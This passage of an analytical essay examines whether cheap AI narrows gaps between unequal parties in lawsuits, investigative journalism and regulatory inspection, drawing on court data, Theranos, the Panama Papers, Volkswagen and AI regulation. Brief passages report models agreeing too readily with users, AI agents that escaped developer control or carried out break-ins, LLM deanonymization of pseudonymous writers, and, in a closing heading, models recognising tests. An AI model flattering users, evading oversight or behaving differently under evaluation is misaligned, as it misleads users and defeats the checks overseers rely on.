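The widest gap in many lawsuits is between a party with a lawyer and a party without one, and cheap AI could narrow it. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) examined more than 4.5 million civil cases in US federal courts, excluding those brought by prisoners. For almost two decades, about 11% of cases involved somebody representing themselves, but in the 2025 fiscal year the share was 16.8%. The number of such cases rose from an average of about 23,200 a year to 41,500. Nearly all of the growth came from plaintiffs. It was largest in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where much of the work is giving a clear account of the facts, and there was almost none in patent and securities cases.

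The courts also had more to process in each case. Shah and Levy counted entries on the docket, a court's running list of the filings, orders and hearings in a case. By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases were generating 158% more entries per court in their first 180 days than before capable AI models became available. Most of that increase came from the larger number of cases, but entries per case also rose, by 38% in self-represented cases and 23% in cases with lawyers.

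This does not yet prove that the courts are overloaded, because a docket entry may take a judge a minute or a week, and the share of self-represented cases that ended within 180 days stayed about the same. But Congress decides how many federal judges there are, so the courts cannot add judges when filings rise. If filings keep growing, judges will have to spend less time on each case or let people wait longer.

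Shah and Levy ran a commercial AI detector on 200 complaints from each year from 2019 to 2026, including complaints by lawyers. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023. The share it flagged rose from 1% in 2023 to 18% in early 2026. Self-represented people were underrepresented in the sample, so the share among their complaints may be higher.

A second study, Cohen-Sasson's *The New Pro Se*, found a similar increase across 2.8 million federal cases. The share of cases brought by self-represented (*pro se*) plaintiffs rose from 11.33% before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 to 16.94% afterwards. Cohen-Sasson then analysed 12,842 of their complaints for signs of AI writing, such as unusually even sentence lengths and words that AI models overuse.

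The flagged complaints looked more professional than the others but did worse. Among complaints not written on a court's form, the flagged ones had a median of 6.0 legal citations per thousand words, and the rest had 4.4. Of the cases that had ended, courts dismissed 61.1% of the flagged ones and 53.6% of the others, and the flagged cases had no higher win rate. Cohen-Sasson concludes that AI has given people "access to drafting" without giving them better access to legal remedies. AI has made complaints full of citations, like other documents, easy to produce, so they no longer show that somebody did the research.

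AI may have helped people file weak claims that they would otherwise have dropped, without making any individual complaint worse. Cohen-Sasson suggests that models which agree too readily with their users could make such claims feel stronger than they are. Many recent cases also remain open, and the dismissal rates may change as they finish. Shah and Levy found that self-represented cases as a whole were ending in roughly the same ways as before. That is compatible with a higher dismissal rate for flagged complaints, because they are a minority and would move the overall figure only slightly.

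Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* rejects the idea that AI explains the surge. Self-represented cases began to rise in 2021, before ChatGPT, and household debt was growing. The largest annual jump came in 2025, when federal agencies that enforce consumer and civil rights law were withdrawing from cases, which may have left people to sue on their own. The critique also objects that the detector had not been tested on legal writing, and that calling these litigants a burden blames poor people for using the only help they can afford.

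The argument about debt is less convincing than the one about enforcement. People who fall behind on payments mostly become defendants, and the number of self-represented defendants in federal court fell slightly. Cohen-Sasson also found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs asking the court to waive its fee fell from 42.3% to 35.9%, which is hard to reconcile with a surge of people in financial trouble. But neither study rules out that the government's retreat drove many people to court in 2025.

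The criticism of the detector is only partly fair. Georgetown Law describes the 1,600 complaints as the work of self-represented people, but the sample also included lawyers' complaints. The detector raised only one false alarm among 800 older complaints, which is good evidence that it works on legal text, although it might make more mistakes on writing by non-native English speakers.

Shah and Levy state that they do not claim to identify a causal effect. Everybody got access to the same models at the same time, so there was no group without AI to compare with. Even so, they call the increase "technology-driven" in their conclusion. AI very probably contributed, given the timing, the kinds of cases and the text of the complaints, but nobody knows how much of the increase it caused.

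So far, cheap AI seems to be helping people get into court without clearly helping them there. It has narrowed the gap between the parties at the pleading stage, where the woman with the burned house needed the least help. It is also giving judges more to read.

### When both sides can produce more

Curl and colleagues doubt that cheaper legal work will make legal results cheaper, because the outcome of a lawsuit depends less on how good a party's work is than on whether it is better than the opponent's. If both sides become more productive, each may do more work.

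In a simple model of how this could happen, two companies are fighting over $100,000, a page of legal work costs each of them $100, and each company's chance of winning equals its share of all the pages filed. If both choose the amount of work that maximises their expected gain, each files 250 pages, spends $25,000 and has a 50% chance of winning. Now suppose AI cuts the cost to $10 a page. Each company still spends $25,000 and has a 50% chance, but it files 2,500 pages, so the judge has 5,000 pages to read instead of 500.

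If only one company gets the cheaper tools, it pays $25 a page while its opponent pays $100. It files 640 pages to the opponent's 160 and wins 80% of the time.

Making work cheaper for both parties does not help the one with a small budget either. Suppose one company can spend only $2,500. At the original price, it files 25 pages, its richer opponent does best by filing about 133, and the company has a 16% chance of winning. At the lower price, both file ten times as many pages, and the company's chance is still 16%.

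The model ignores the merits of the case, and real courts limit the length of many filings. More pages do not always help, since a judge may prefer the shorter brief. Still, the 23% rise in docket entries per case among parties with lawyers is consistent with the model.

Curl and colleagues take their main historical evidence from companies' move to electronic documents. Software made documents easier to search, but there were also many more to demand and disclose. Large American companies reported that their average annual costs in major lawsuits rose from $66 million in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. Curl and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to say how much of the increase was due to digitisation. Higher costs can also affect who wins, because the side facing higher costs to continue tends to settle on worse terms.

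Curl and colleagues' argument is much weaker for people who currently file nothing. In the model, a party that files no pages has no chance, so its first page is worth far more than the opponent's thousandth. A person who answers a debt claim with a few accurate sentences turns a certain loss into a case that the collector has to prove. Curl and colleagues give this as an example of where AI could help. They also note that some legal work, such as planning an estate, has no opponent who can respond.

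The other side can use cheap AI too. Markovic (2025), in *Equal Justice and Generative AI*, warns that wealthy parties may use it against ordinary people where hiring a lawyer is now impractical. A landlord who would never pay a lawyer to pursue $80 might use a model to pursue 400 tenants for $80 each. The tenants would need legal help, and the court would have 400 more cases. Curl and colleagues cite a rough estimate by the legal scholar Yonathan Arbel that AI will increase litigation two to five times.

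Cheap AI is therefore most likely to narrow the gap for people who would otherwise have no help and to do little for parties who already have lawyers, but it will give judges more work in both cases.

### Legal aid, neutral experts and equality of arms

Courts dealt with unequal parties long before AI, and some of their remedies may still work. One is legal aid, which pays for lawyers for people who cannot afford them. The Philadelphia study shows that the form of this help matters a great deal, since public money paid for both groups of lawyers but their clients fared very differently. A legal aid office that buys a good model but has nobody to check its answers and no money for experts may resemble the less successful group.

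Legal aid also competes with the courts for money. Arbel calculated that moving all US spending on civil legal aid, about $2.7 billion, to the federal courts would increase their capacity by at most 30%, though they would probably need to double it. Moving the money would also take lawyers away from the people who most need them and leave judges with more one-sided cases.

Markovic proposes training "justice tech workers" to help people without lawyers use AI responsibly, and requiring the parties in such cases to verify their facts and legal authorities. But American rules against practising law without a licence may prevent these workers from helping. New York has a form that lets people answer a debt claim by ticking boxes, one of which is for "laches", a defence based on unreasonable delay. Curl and colleagues describe how the nonprofit Upsolve trained volunteers to explain the form and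 went to court to protect them from prosecution. Upsolve won that protection at first but lost it on appeal. An organisation that offers the same help through an AI model cannot be sure that doing so is legal.

Under Rule 706 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a judge can also appoint a neutral expert, whom both parties pay. In the heater case, a neutral engineer could run the fire simulation with each side's assumptions and explain which ones affect the result, so that the judge would depend less on the manufacturer's experts. A judge can also appoint a *special master*, a neutral person who could supervise the search of the manufacturer's files so that the parties do not fight over each use of AI.

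Neutral experts reduce the need for parity between the parties but don't remove it. Experts make mistakes, and if only the manufacturer can afford to check their work, only mistakes that hurt the manufacturer will be exposed. The woman may also be unable to pay half of the expert's fee.

Under the principle of *equality of arms* in European human rights law, each party must have a reasonable opportunity to present its case under conditions that do not put it at a substantial disadvantage to its opponent. The best-known example is the libel suit that McDonald's brought in England against two campaigners, Helen Steel and David Morris, over a leaflet. The trial took 313 days in court. Steel and Morris had little money and legal aid did not cover libel, so they mostly defended themselves, with some help from volunteer lawyers. In 2005, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the lack of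 legal aid had denied them a fair trial, but added that the state does not have to pay for complete equality between the parties.

On that reasoning, a party would have no right to a model as good as its opponent's, but it would have a better claim if it could not test a decisive piece of evidence at all. In the case of the burned house, a judge could apply this principle by excluding the manufacturer's simulation unless the woman's expert received the software, the data and enough computing time to rerun it.

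## Investigative journalism: sources, documents and verification

Unlike courts, investigative reporters cannot punish witnesses who lie or order a company to hand over its files. They also tend to have less money and expertise than the people they investigate, so they rely on insiders who talk, documents that somebody leaks or has to publish, and contradictions between records that nobody expected a reporter to compare.

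An investigation usually starts with a tip. The reporter then collects documents, analyses them, verifies what they seem to show and asks the person or company under investigation to respond. Lawyers review the draft before publication. Two famous investigations that predate today's AI models were difficult at different steps. To expose the blood-testing company Theranos, a reporter had to get people to talk. The Panama Papers reporters already had 11.5 million leaked files and had to make sense of them.

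### Tips and the people behind them

Theranos claimed that it could run the full range of laboratory tests on a few drops of blood, and investors valued it at $9 billion. In late 2014, John Carreyrou of the Wall Street Journal read a magazine profile of its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, and found parts of it odd. A few weeks later, a pathologist who wrote a blog sent him a tip. The pathologist had heard from Richard Fuisz, who had lost a patent case against Holmes and held a grudge, Carreyrou told Knowledge at Wharton. But Fuisz had just been in touch with Theranos's former laboratory director, who had seen the problems himself.

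The director agreed to be a confidential source even though the company's lawyers were threatening to sue him. According to the Journal's account in the Reynolds Center for Business Journalism's *How they did it* (2016), Carreyrou then spent several months corroborating the story with other former employees, some of whom let him review documents. He also visited doctors' offices in Phoenix, where Theranos was selling its tests, to ask about suspicious results. AHCJ's *Don’t believe the hype* adds that he found one family doctor through the review site Yelp.

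Carreyrou could not have assessed the machine himself, and Holmes never gave him an interview. He didn't need her engineers' expertise, because people who had worked with the machine could tell him that it gave inaccurate results, and the doctors could tell him about patients whose results looked wrong.

AI can help a reporter find former employees and prepare questions for them, but it does little to persuade a frightened person to talk. It can be much more useful to a company trying to identify a reporter's sources. Carreyrou told Marketplace (*How Theranos, a Silicon Valley star, came tumbling down*, 2018) that Theranos identified several of his sources and very likely hired private investigators to follow them.

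That kind of detective work is getting easier. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that identified pseudonymous users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, from what they had written. Matching its high precision would have taken a dedicated human investigator hours. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) describes an agent that infers who wrote a news article from its style and content, and lists whistleblowers among the people at risk. The agent can also advise writers on how to disguise their style, which may help sources.

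A company looking for a leaker has an easier task than these researchers because it has a list of employees and often knows who opened which file. If 300 people could read a leaked memo and 40 of them opened it that month, a model only has to compare those 40 people's messages with the details in the reporter's questions. The company may still accuse the wrong person, but that would frighten other employees just as much. At this step, AI probably helps the subject more than the reporter, and the damage is hard to see because sources who expect to be caught don't contact reporters.

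### A whistleblower who did not exist

AI can also supply reporters with fake sources. In January 2026, a self-described software engineer wrote on Reddit that a food delivery company gave its drivers a "desperation score" and hid well-paid orders from those who would accept anything. The post received 86,000 upvotes. Casey Newton, who runs the technology newsletter Platformer, contacted the author and received a photograph of an Uber Eats employee badge and an 18-page confidential document full of charts and formulas.

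In Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*, Newton admits the document fooled him at first because he lacked the technical knowledge to see that it was nonsense. He became suspicious when its author could not name a colleague who might explain it. He then asked Google's Gemini model about the badge, and it found a hidden watermark that Google puts in AI-generated images. When Newton asked for a name and a LinkedIn profile, the author ended the conversation. A former engineer at a ride-sharing company later pointed out mistakes in the document.

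Newton writes that for most of his career he would have found such a document highly credible, largely because it would have taken so much work to fake. Newsrooms, like the officials who read grant applications, had treated effort as evidence. Others were less careful than Newton. Jones (2026), in *AI-generated Reddit post shows challenges in detecting fact from fiction*, reports that some news outlets lent the allegations credibility before journalists exposed the hoax.

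Fakes can do harm even if reporters catch every one, because checking them takes time. Suppose a newsroom receives 20 serious tips a month, of which 5 are genuine, and has time to check 10. If it cannot tell them apart before checking, it will check an average of 2.5 genuine tips a month. If AI-written fakes raise the total to 100, that average will fall to one every two months. Alexios Mantzarlis, who writes about digital deception, told Newton that Russian influence operations already use bogus leads to waste reporters' time. A company that expected an unfavourable story could do the same.

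The watermark helped only because the hoaxer had used a Google tool. Asking to speak to a second person is more reliable and takes no technical skill, but a hoaxer with better AI could invent that person too. Reporters should therefore find the second person themselves, just as auditors should find a bank's address without the client's help. AI helps the forger more than the reporter here, though careful checking can limit the advantage.

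### Reading millions of files

The Panama Papers were files from Mossack Fonseca, a Panamanian law firm that set up offshore companies for wealthy clients. An anonymous source gave them to the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung, which shared them with the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ). ICIJ had a staff of 12, and one person reading a file a minute for eight hours every day would have needed about 66 years to read them all.

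ICIJ's *Wrangling 2.6TB of data* explains how more than 370 journalists worked through the data in a year. Between 30 and 40 rented servers turned scanned pages into text, and about 99% of the material ended up in a searchable index. Programmers also rebuilt the law firm's client database so reporters could see who was connected to which company. A reporter could upload a list of a country's politicians and get back every match, including near matches such as a name with the surname first.

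Mossack Fonseca's lawyers understood offshore companies far better than most of these reporters did. But many of the best stories depended simply on whose name was in the file, and the lawyers had recorded those names without expecting outsiders to read them.

Today's models can search by meaning as well as by name. On 30 January 2026, the US Justice Department released more than three million pages about Jeffrey Epstein, a financier and convicted sex offender. The release included about 1.1 million emails and 200,000 images and videos. *The New York Times’s A.I. Toolkit for Investigative Journalism*, the newspaper's Online Journalism Awards entry, describes tools that searched the images by content and removed duplicates, and an AI agent that answered reporters' questions with citations to the files. Reporters treat the agent's answers as leads and check every quote and finding against the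 original before publication.

People still had to do the checking. Two weeks after the release, about 24 Times journalists had reviewed roughly 3% of the material, according to The Root's *What NYT Journalists Are Finding in The Epstein Files*. At that pace, they would have needed more than a year to finish. The share examined was roughly 3%, or close to 100% if a machine's search counts as an examination.

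The Reuters Institute interviewed editors at five newsrooms about the Epstein files. It reports that AI tools made mistakes, particularly around redacted passages, and an editor at the Guardian worried that the tools could overstate someone's connection to Epstein. So reporters also looked for outside evidence, such as flight logs that could confirm a meeting mentioned in an email.

These checks catch false leads but not material the tools missed. One of the BBC's most important stories came from a listener who had searched the files herself for initials, shortened names and places. She found an email in which Andrew Mountbatten-Windsor, the former Prince Andrew, appeared to share confidential documents with Epstein while he was a British trade envoy. Police arrested him in February on suspicion of misconduct in public office.

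Other newsrooms used AI on a smaller scale. The Decoder's *This year's Pulitzer Prizes saw a record number of winners disclose AI* reports that eight winners and finalists in 2026 disclosed using AI. The Associated Press used a language model to search tens of thousands of leaked documents about Chinese surveillance technology. The Minnesota Star Tribune had ChatGPT translate a diary written in imitation Cyrillic and then asked language experts to check the translation. The New York Times reversed the usual order, sorting cryptocurrency cases by hand and then using GPT-5 to look for errors.

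AI helps reporters most in collecting and analysing documents, especially records that already exist. The people and companies they investigate can respond by keeping cleaner records. A company could have a model warn employees before they send an incriminating email, or check its invoices, minutes and reports for contradictions every night, while there is still time to explain them away. It would have much more trouble cleaning up records held by others, such as a customer's emails or a land registry, so comparing a company's records with those of outsiders will remain useful even when its own files look perfect.

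### A match that nobody can confirm

Carreyrou later moved to the New York Times, where he investigated who invented Bitcoin under the name Satoshi Nakamoto. AI tools searched hundreds of thousands of posts on old mailing lists for unusual grammar and technical terms that also appear in Nakamoto's writing. In April 2026, the newspaper named the British cryptographer Adam Back as the most compelling candidate. Back denied being Nakamoto and, in a post quoted by Quartz (2026), attributed the evidence to coincidence and to "similar phrases from people with similar experience and interests".

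The newspaper says that it rigorously checked the analysis against the original posts. That can establish that Back wrote the phrases, but not that only he could have written Nakamoto's. A reporter who compares enough habits of style will find some that fit almost any plausible candidate, and one who already suspects somebody may stop there. Schneier (2026), who had belonged to one of the mailing lists, remained undecided in *Is "Satoshi Nakamoto" Really Adam Back?*, writing, "The article is convincing, but it's written to be convincing."

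In the Theranos investigation, Carreyrou could ask people who had worked in the laboratory. In this investigation he had much more text and much better software, but no witness who could confirm the answer. AI helps reporters analyze evidence and produce persuasive theories more than it helps them verify those theories.

### The reply, the lawyers and publication

Reporters ask the subject of a story to reply because it is fair and because the reply may expose a mistake, but asking also shows the subject what the reporters know. When the Journal took its findings to Theranos, the company's president, Sunny Balwani, flew to Phoenix and, according to some of the doctors who had spoken to Carreyrou, pressed them to recant. David Boies, one of America's best-known litigators, came to the newsroom twice to try to stop the story. The Journal's editors and lawyers had followed the reporting from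 early on and stood by it, and the first article came out in October 2015, ten months after Carreyrou began. In AHCJ's *When pursuing investigative pieces, Wall Street Journal reporter suggests getting legal advice*, Carreyrou recommends involving a lawyer early.

Lawyers as expensive as Boies have limited time, but a company with strong AI could answer a list of questions within an hour with fifty pages of data and a legal threat against each planned sentence. The newspaper's lawyers would have to read all of it. Reporters can use AI too, to link every sentence of a draft to its evidence and look for weak points before the subject does. That may be enough for a national newspaper, whereas a small one might drop the story because it cannot afford to find out which threats are empty. (Threats don't come only from the subject. In the Wirecard affair, Germany's financial regulator filed a criminal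 complaint against two of the Financial Times reporters.)

Fast rebuttals are sometimes useful, because a subject falsely accused by an AI-generated document deserves a quick way to refute it. The food delivery hoax never named a company, but readers suspected DoorDash, among others, and Axios' *DoorDash responds to AI hoax* (2026) reports that the company had to assure the public that the post did not describe its business. Still, AI probably favours the subject during the reply and legal review, by a wide margin if the newsroom is small.

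A published story then has to persuade people with more power than the reporter. Theranos voided two years of results from its own machine, Walgreens ended their partnership, and juries convicted Holmes and Balwani of fraud in 2022. Iceland's prime minister resigned after the Panama Papers, and ICIJ estimates that governments have recovered at least $1.3 billion because of them. In April 2026, ten years after publication, a German court convicted a former co-owner of Mossack Fonseca of aiding tax evasion, ICIJ reported.

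AI could weaken this last step by making genuine evidence easier to dismiss. Editors told the Reuters Institute that AI-generated fakes were circulating alongside the real Epstein files, so a subject can plausibly suggest that an embarrassing email is fake. Newsrooms can respond by publishing the originals for readers to check, unless that would expose a source.

### What happens when a newspaper closes

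If the people and institutions under investigation gain more from AI than reporters do, some stories will never appear. Nobody can count the missing stories, but economists have studied places where the local newspaper closed or shrank.

Gao, Lee and Murphy (2020), in *Financing dies in darkness?*, looked at 204 American counties that lost a daily newspaper between 1996 and 2015. They measured the interest that local governments paid on new bonds, on the theory that lenders charge more when nobody is watching how officials spend the money. Three years or more after a closure, the rate was 5.5 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) higher than it would otherwise have been. For bonds that depend on the income of a single project, it was 10.6 points higher. An extra ten basis points on a typical $65 million issue lasting ten years costs

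$65 million × 0.001 × 10 = $650,000

A declining local economy could close a newspaper and also make lending riskier. Gao and colleagues therefore compared each county with a neighbour of similar population that still had its newspaper, and found a gap of 7.3 basis points. Closures had no significant effect in counties that still had many newspapers. The effect also appeared in an analysis of only the closures linked to the arrival of Craigslist, a website that took away newspapers' classified advertising. Government wages rose as a share of all wages in the affected counties, which suggests that officials did become less careful.

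However, 152 of the 296 newspapers that dropped out of the data had only cut back to fewer than four days a week, not closed. Gao and colleagues say that leaving out such cases did not significantly change the main result.

Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter (2022), in *When the local newspaper leaves town*, used a stricter definition and studied companies. They followed 1,357 factories, shops and other facilities near 33 daily newspapers that shut down. They compared the change in violations of federal rules, from the three years before a closure to the three years after, with the trend at facilities elsewhere. Penalties rose by 15.2% and the number of violations by 1.1%. The effect was concentrated in counties with only one newspaper and among the larger, better-known companies that a newspaper would be most likely to cover.

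The direction of this result is more trustworthy than its exact size. Most facilities have no violation in a typical year, which makes percentage changes in penalties sensitive to the statistical method, although Heese and colleagues report that an alternative method gave consistent results. They studied only publicly listed companies, some of which may have moved misconduct from one facility to another. The data also include only violations that regulators caught, so if regulators caught a smaller share after the newspaper closed, the true increase was larger.

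Investigations can be worth far more to the public than they cost. The economist James Hamilton studied 12,000 entries for an American investigative reporting prize. He told CJR (*Book aims to pin down economic return on investigative reporting*, 2017) that the average story took six months, nearly 15% led to investigations by others and just over 1% led to new laws. Prize entries are presumably better than ordinary work, so the rates for investigative reporting in general may be lower.

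In Nieman Reports, Hamilton estimates the value of a Washington Post series on shootings by the city's police. The series cost about $487,000. The police tightened their rules, spent $4.2 million on training and killed four people the next year, down from twelve. Valuing each of the eight lives at $9.2 million, the figure American regulators use, gives a net benefit of $69.4 million, or over $140 for every dollar the newspaper spent. This estimate credits the series with the entire fall in deaths, but some of it might have happened anyway, since reporters tend to investigate when the numbers are unusually bad. If the series saved only two of the eight lives, the return would still be about $29 per dollar.

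Newspapers receive very little of the money their investigations save the public. Hamilton estimates that a series on North Carolina's probation system, which cost $216,500, produced $287 in benefits per dollar, but only 6% of the state's households paid for the printed newspaper that ran it. Companies under investigation keep whatever they save by avoiding exposure, so they can justify spending far more on AI than a newsroom can, even when the public would gain more from the newsroom's spending.

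Some stories need hardly any analysis. In Bell, a poor town of about 37,000 people near Los Angeles, the local newspaper shut down in the late 1990s. Gao and colleagues recount how the town manager's salary rose from $72,000 in 1993 to $787,637 by 2010, when Los Angeles Times reporters investigated. Within two months, prosecutors had charged eight officials. An AI model could have flagged the salary in seconds, given the payroll. Residents had tried to get the media's attention, but few reporters were left to cover the town.

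## Regulatory inspection: measuring facts and judging explanations

Unlike reporters, who have to ask for documents, inspectors can usually demand them, enter the building and take measurements. These powers can make up for weak analytic capacity, but how much depends on the kind of inspection.

An inspector who puts a probe into a factory's chimney is making a *physical measurement*. If she reads the factory's calculation that its new filter will work, she is *reviewing the firm's own analysis*. Some laws let the factory's engineers approve the filter on the inspectorate's behalf, which is *delegated supervision*. The inspectorate then oversees the engineers more than the filter.

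Inspectors need the least parity with the firm when they take measurements. They need much more when they review an analysis, for the same reasons that auditors need it to check a fair value. When regulators delegate the judgment, they leave it to people who fully understand the firm's work but whose careers depend on the firm.

### Weighing plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. Its inspectors deal with physicists who know their own plants far better than any visitor could. The agency has therefore built much of its system around things it can count, weigh or seal.

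The International Atomic Energy Agency's basic unit for plutonium is 8 kg, roughly the amount from which a country might make a first bomb. Each plant keeps accounts in which the opening stock, plus what arrives, minus what leaves, should equal the closing stock. Inspectors count the containers, measure some of them with their own instruments and send samples to the agency's laboratories. They seal stores they have already checked so that they don't have to measure everything again. The agency's traditional metal seal has random scratches on its inner surface, which the agency photographs before use and checks against the photograph when the seal comes back.

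Suppose a store holds 1,000 containers with 1 kg of plutonium in each. If 8 kg has gone and the thief emptied whole containers, eight are empty. The number that inspectors must open to have a 90% chance of finding at least one is about

1,000 × (1 − 0.1^(1/8)) ≈ 250

If the same 8 kg were taken from 80 containers, 100 g from each, measuring about 28 containers would be enough, but the instruments would have to detect a 10% shortfall. Inspectors therefore combine many rough measurements with a few precise ones, and they can do all of this without having to follow an argument by the country's physicists.

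In 1992, North Korea told the International Atomic Energy Agency that it had separated plutonium only once, producing about 90 grams. The agency's analysis of samples from the site indicated that North Korea had done so several times. The analysis relied on the rate at which radioactive atoms decay, which North Korea could not change whatever it wrote in its accounts.

Measurement has limits even here. In a plant that handles eight tonnes of plutonium a year, a 1% error is 80 kg, ten times the agency's basic unit, so inspectors must also rely on cameras and on knowing how material flows through the plant. They can also measure only what they know about. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq pursued a secret weapons programme while the agency was inspecting its declared material. Since 1997, the agency has asked countries to accept wider access, and it also studies satellite images and trade records.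 Choosing where to look takes analysis, so a country with much better AI would gain more at this stage than when inspectors weigh material.

### Volkswagen's explanations

American regulators rely mainly on manufacturers to run laboratory emissions tests on new cars and submit the results, and they repeat only some of the tests themselves. Volkswagen exploited this system with software that recognised laboratory tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them.

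The discovery came from outside the government. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, hired a small team at West Virginia University to measure emissions from diesel cars on American roads. The team tested a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5, using portable instruments that sampled the exhaust while the cars were driven. The routes in California included motorways, city streets and hills, and the team also drove the Passat nearly 4,000 km between Los Angeles and Seattle.

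The team's 2014 report found that the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The BMW generally stayed within the limit, except on hilly rural roads. Both Volkswagens passed when tested in a laboratory run by California's air regulator.

Cars of the same model run the same software, so testing one Jetta could reveal a good deal about a very large number of them. Three cars would be far too few, by contrast, to estimate how well drivers maintain their engines. The measurements could not show why the emissions were so high, so the regulators asked Volkswagen.

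For more than a year, Volkswagen offered technical explanations for the high emissions. It recalled cars for a software update in December 2014, but their emissions were still too high when California tested them again. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, after the regulators made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesels without a proper explanation. The US Environmental Protection Agency counted about 482,000 affected cars in the United States, and Volkswagen reported about 11 million worldwide.

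Volkswagen had the advantage when regulators were judging its explanations, because its engineers knew what the software did. The regulators made progress by measuring again and by refusing approval without a satisfactory answer. With today's AI, the company could have produced better explanations, and many more of them, but the exhaust would have been the same. However, the road test worked only because the software did not detect it. Software that detected the instruments in the boot could have passed that test too.

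### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) cannot check every part of an airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf. When it certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017, about 1,500 people at Boeing worked in this system, and the FAA office that oversaw them had around 45 staff.

The Boeing 737 MAX had a new flight-control function, MCAS, that could push the nose down without any action by the pilots. It relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings triggered it repeatedly and two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

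The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, examined the certification and reported in 2019 that the FAA had not been sufficiently aware of MCAS. Boeing's documents described it in fragments, and nobody had evaluated it as a complete function. In a separate investigation, the National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond correctly to a false activation. Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator, but without the many other alarms that a failed sensor would set off.

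According to the House transportation committee's 2020 report, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator in 2012 and judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA. In a company survey that the committee cited, 39% of responding employees who acted for the FAA said they had perceived undue pressure.

An FAA engineer with a full description of MCAS could probably have understood the danger of relying on one sensor. Much of the failure was therefore a lack of information, which a better model would not have supplied. But the FAA also lacked rough parity in practice, because 45 people could not piece together the full picture from fragments spread across the paperwork for an entire aircraft. AI might help considerably with that. The Boeing employees already had the knowledge and needed protection from their managers more than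 they needed better tools.

The FAA did not always act on what it knew, either. After the first crash, its own analysis estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nothing changed. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came about three months after the analysis.

Some technology executives want delegated supervision for AI. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a body modelled on FINRA, through which the American securities industry supervises its own brokers. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, reply that FINRA works only because the SEC oversees it and Congress wrote the laws it enforces. They also cite Better Markets, a campaign group that doubts whether FINRA polices brokers adequately even with that support.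 An AI version without a capable public agency above it would resemble the Boeing arrangement without its 45 FAA staff.

### What governments can demand from AI developers

State testing of AI models combines all three forms of inspection. Officials can run a model and measure what it does, read the developer's safety case, or rely on tests by the developer's staff. Britain and the European Union have taken very different approaches.

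Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has considerable analytic capacity. It lists £66 million in annual funding and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. But as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, it has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. In September 2026, the White House asked leading developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days. Unlike the dispute over Mythos in the spring, this one affected an overseer that developers already trusted.

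In November, Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee observed in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. The report lists ten gaps in British policy, including the lack of powers to obtain models or halt their use. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, had already called for a dedicated regulator with such powers, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

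The government has moved the other way. In August, the AI minister defended voluntary testing but did not rule out a law, as eWeek reported in *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). By December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, was rejecting calls for compulsory independent tests. The reason, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), is that most leading developers are American or Chinese, and a country that acts alone might lose access to their technology. This is a serious objection for a medium-sized market. But an institute that depends on the goodwill of the companies it tests has a similar problem, since it could lose access to the next model after a harsh report.

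Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has had the legal power to demand information, request access to a model, require a developer to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model, according to the European Commission's help page for the AI Act. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The Commission's *Article 92* allows the Office to evaluate a model itself only after consulting a board of member states, and only if the information it already has is insufficient or it is investigating an EU-wide risk.

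Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access can extend to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its source code and everything the developer's own employees can reach. The Commission can order the company to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. This matters for parity because a company that can see the evaluators' questions can prepare for the next round. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. When it appoints outside experts, it must consider their contracts with AI companies over at least the previous year.

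So far, the Office has mainly asked questions. It calls discussions with developers its "first tool of choice". Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates its first formal requests to 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. When the Office reads the written answers, it is in the same position as the regulators who read Volkswagen's explanations.

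The EU AI Office may also lack the staff to do much more. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, Soares (2026) counted 145 employees in July, 34 of them working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The European Commission has proposed 38 more employees. A panel of 60 independent experts advises the Office, and the Commission convened a special meeting of the panel in October about models that had escaped their developers' control. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) warns that few outside evaluators are qualified to assess the most advanced models.

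The law may also leave a gap. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that some lawyers doubt the AI Act covers the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents, because its research exemption puts testing beyond the Office's reach. If they are right, the Office has strong powers over a model only once it is on sale, although a dangerous flaw would be easier to contain before then.

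### When a model recognises the test

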